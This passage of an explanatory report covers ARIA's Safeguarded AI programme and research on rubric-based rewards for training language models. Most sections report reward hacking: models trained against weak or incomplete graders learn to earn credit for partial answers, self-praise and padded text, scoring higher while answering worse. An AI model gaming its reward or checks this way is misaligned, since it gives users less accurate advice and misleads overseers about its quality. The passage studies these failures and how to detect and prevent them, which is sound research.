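Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine is useful only if the machine you are using is the one the proof describes. Inspecting every circuit for faults or hidden changes may be impossible, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

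The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024, through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed before Ammann took over. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that requires such guarantees.

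In 2025 nine British research teams started work on applications, as University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. One of the applications was self-driving cars. University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) announced a £460,000 project to study, in simulation, how to make a safety case for a car that uses advanced AI models. The announcement describes the project's aims but reports no results.

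ARIA has since changed its plans twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

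Some of the remaining work could help with physical systems. ARIA funds 22 projects on the underlying theory, including new kinds of certificate. Suppose a controller halves the difference x between a room's temperature and its target every minute. If V = x², then each minute V falls to (x/2)² = x²/4, a quarter of its previous value. V keeps shrinking whatever the starting temperature, so the room approaches its target. To use V as a certificate, a checker only has to confirm that V always shrinks, without simulating the room. For something as complicated as a power grid, a neural network could search for a suitable V, and a small trusted program could check it. The certificate still assumes that the controller really halves the difference, which may not be true if someone opens a window.

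As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page described no completed physical system with a safety guarantee. The most developed physical application it mentions is in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team working on it has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply processes, and is now building and testing tools with companies. ARIA has also put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

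Ammann's thesis lists convincing demonstrations among the things the programme still has to produce. Its main evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. In HACMS, testers made sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and verified software components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood them. This was a success for software security, but it didn't involve a proof that the helicopter would fly safely.

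The move to cybersecurity fits Dickson's prediction that formal verification would do more for software than for machines in the physical world. It doesn't confirm the prediction, because ARIA was responding to the speed of AI progress, not to failures in its physical projects, and the first-round projects can still run to their planned end. Ammann also accepts part of Dickson's last objection, since the thesis lists the question of how outsiders can know that a proof belongs to the system they are using as an unsolved problem. The programme ends in 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann had not decided whether to open another funding round before then.

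## Open-ended answers judged by rubrics

A program can check a proof or a car's following distance, but no fixed rule can decide whether medical advice is good. Good advice has to be accurate, suit the patient, mention the important risks and leave out distractions. If a language model gives each answer a single score, nobody can see what the score is based on. As a compromise, a rubric splits quality into separate criteria that people can read, and a learned grader decides whether an answer meets each one.

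### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each answer a 1 for every criterion it met and a 0 for every criterion it missed. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

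r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is the verdict on criterion j and wⱼ is its weight.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers. The long one discusses the case carefully but recommends all 780 mEq, and the short one is only "about 150 mEq over four hours".

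| Criterion | Weight | Long, dangerous answer | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
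| Avoids recommending the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36 |

The dangerous answer scores higher because its smaller merits earn more points in total than the correct dose does. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked slightly better in their tests.

A rubric can also include exact checks. If a program decides the only criterion by comparing the answer with a key, the formula reduces to answer matching.

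### What rubrics gain over a single score

To compare rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score from the grader | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
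| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answers, but the rubrics added about four more points. HealthBench uses rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids both problems, the rubric-trained model still did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than the one trained on a single score.

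In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics extracted from published papers. They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They rated these plans better at meeting the stated requirements in 77% of comparisons, but clearer in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%. Goel and colleagues suspect that their grader was poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort.

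Rubrics can also help where a machine can check the final answer. In mathematics, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding the reasoning with a rubric gave better results than rewarding only the final answer. The rubric reward also reduced "miracle steps", which are unsupported jumps to the right answer, by 71%.

### When the grader gives credit too easily

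*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal (2026), examines how much of this kind of improvement is real. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models that played no part in the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers to 300 test questions.

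Every 25 updates, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, and counted how many of these all three panel members rejected:

| Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
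| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, which neither the training grader nor the panel scored, the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%.

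The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size. Some met only part of a criterion, such as naming two of three required symptoms. Some implied a required point without stating it, and some discussed the right topic without making the right claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three types was nearly the same. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends that each criterion cover only one aspect of quality, which should make partial answers harder to mistake for complete ones.

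The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong grader's runs may therefore have been deserved. The weak grader matched the experts less well, so the steep rise in its rejected credits is harder to attribute to panel error.

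A controlled experiment confirms that a fault in the grader can cause training to make a model worse. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained self-praise. A model trained without the bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, while one trained with it fell to 36.1. In two of the eight combinations of planted fault and task, however, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

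Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In the runs with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

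### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained medical model with the one trained by the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

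| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on avoiding faults, such as false statements. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but impossible to list every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell slightly. The answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

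Using the strong grader instead of the weak one cut the decline in overall quality by about half in medicine and by more in science, but didn't eliminate it. Even a perfect grader wouldn't penalise a fault that the rubric didn't mention.

The ratings without a rubric also came from models, which were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. The team ran each set-up only once. Even so, all three panel members, from different companies, agreed on the direction of the change.

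*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine but attributes much of it to adding up the criteria. In the bicarbonate example, several easy points made up for a dangerous dose. In this paper, a model trained on a weighted sum replied to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

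The experiment measured how many detailed rubric criteria the answers met, and also how well they did on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training:

| Model | Detailed rubric | Doctors' separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if every criterion is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
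| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone wasn't the problem. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered a third or more of the loss, but every trained model in the table still did far worse than the untrained one on the doctors' criteria.

The damage also depended on the subject. In creative writing, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, and usually preferred it in general dialogue.

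### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a simplified reward is safe to optimise. For a policy π, let T(π) be the average reward by the true standard, meaning everything people want, and let P(π) be the average reward by the proxy, the simplified standard used in training. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

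P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the training reward but make the behaviour worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

Suppose a medical system has three policies, and a program rewards it for a diagnosis that matches the answer key:

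| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives the right diagnosis | 10 | 1 |
| B: admits it is unsure and refers the patient to a doctor | 6 | 0 |
| C: confidently gives a wrong diagnosis | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, the proxy is unhackable. It correctly ranks A first, though it doesn't distinguish B from C. But a system that guesses might behave like A 10% of the time and like C the other 90%. Its proxy reward is 0.1 and its true value is 1, so the proxy ranks it above B, even though B's true value is 6.

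Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. If a system can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true standard does, or if one of the two standards gives every policy the same value. Otherwise, a proxy that does not reflect every real difference between the available policies is hackable.

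In the example, a system that already uses some of A, B and C could increase right diagnoses by 1 percentage point and wrong ones by 6 points, while making 7 points fewer referrals. The proxy would rise by 0.01, but the true value would change by 10 × 0.01 − 6 × 0.07 = −0.32. Whenever two standards weigh outcomes differently, some small trade of this kind raises the score on one and lowers it on the other.

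Safe simplifications exist when the list of policies is finite. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for only two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for only one is hackable because cleaning that room alone would score higher than cleaning the other two. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list has some unhackable proxy that isn't a copy of the true ranking, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition to exclude a degenerate case.

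The theorem depends only on the rewards that policies receive, so it applies equally to a checker that outputs 0 or 1 and a learned grader that outputs a score such as 7.3. Even a bug-free proof checker is hackable if people also want proofs they can understand. Similarly, fixing every mistake in a learned grader would not fix omissions in its rubric.

But a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to be found in training, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict. The theorem about omitted attributes predicts severe harm but needs stronger assumptions.

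### What limiting optimisation changes

Keeping a system close to its starting behaviour can prevent harm, but it doesn't make a hackable proxy unhackable, because the theorem applies even when only a small range of adjustments is possible. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that penalising departures from the starting policy can prevent reward hacking when the proxy correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Marklund and colleagues similarly prove that, under certain conditions, even a very crude proxy can improve on current performance if the system's capabilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable system that maximises the same proxy would cause a catastrophe.

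In simulations for *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a rule for stopping early always prevented the true reward from declining, but lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average.

Developers also need to know when to stop training, and they can't judge this from the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may start to fall while the proxy is still rising. Goel and colleagues relied on a second, stronger grader instead. Its scores began to diverge from the training grader's after about 120 steps, so they chose the model from step 100.

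Sometimes training has no good stopping point. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model's score on the doctors' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeated run. A penalty strong enough to prevent the fall also prevented most of the learning. Developers then have to change the rubric or how they combine its criteria, because training more gently on the same reward helps very little.
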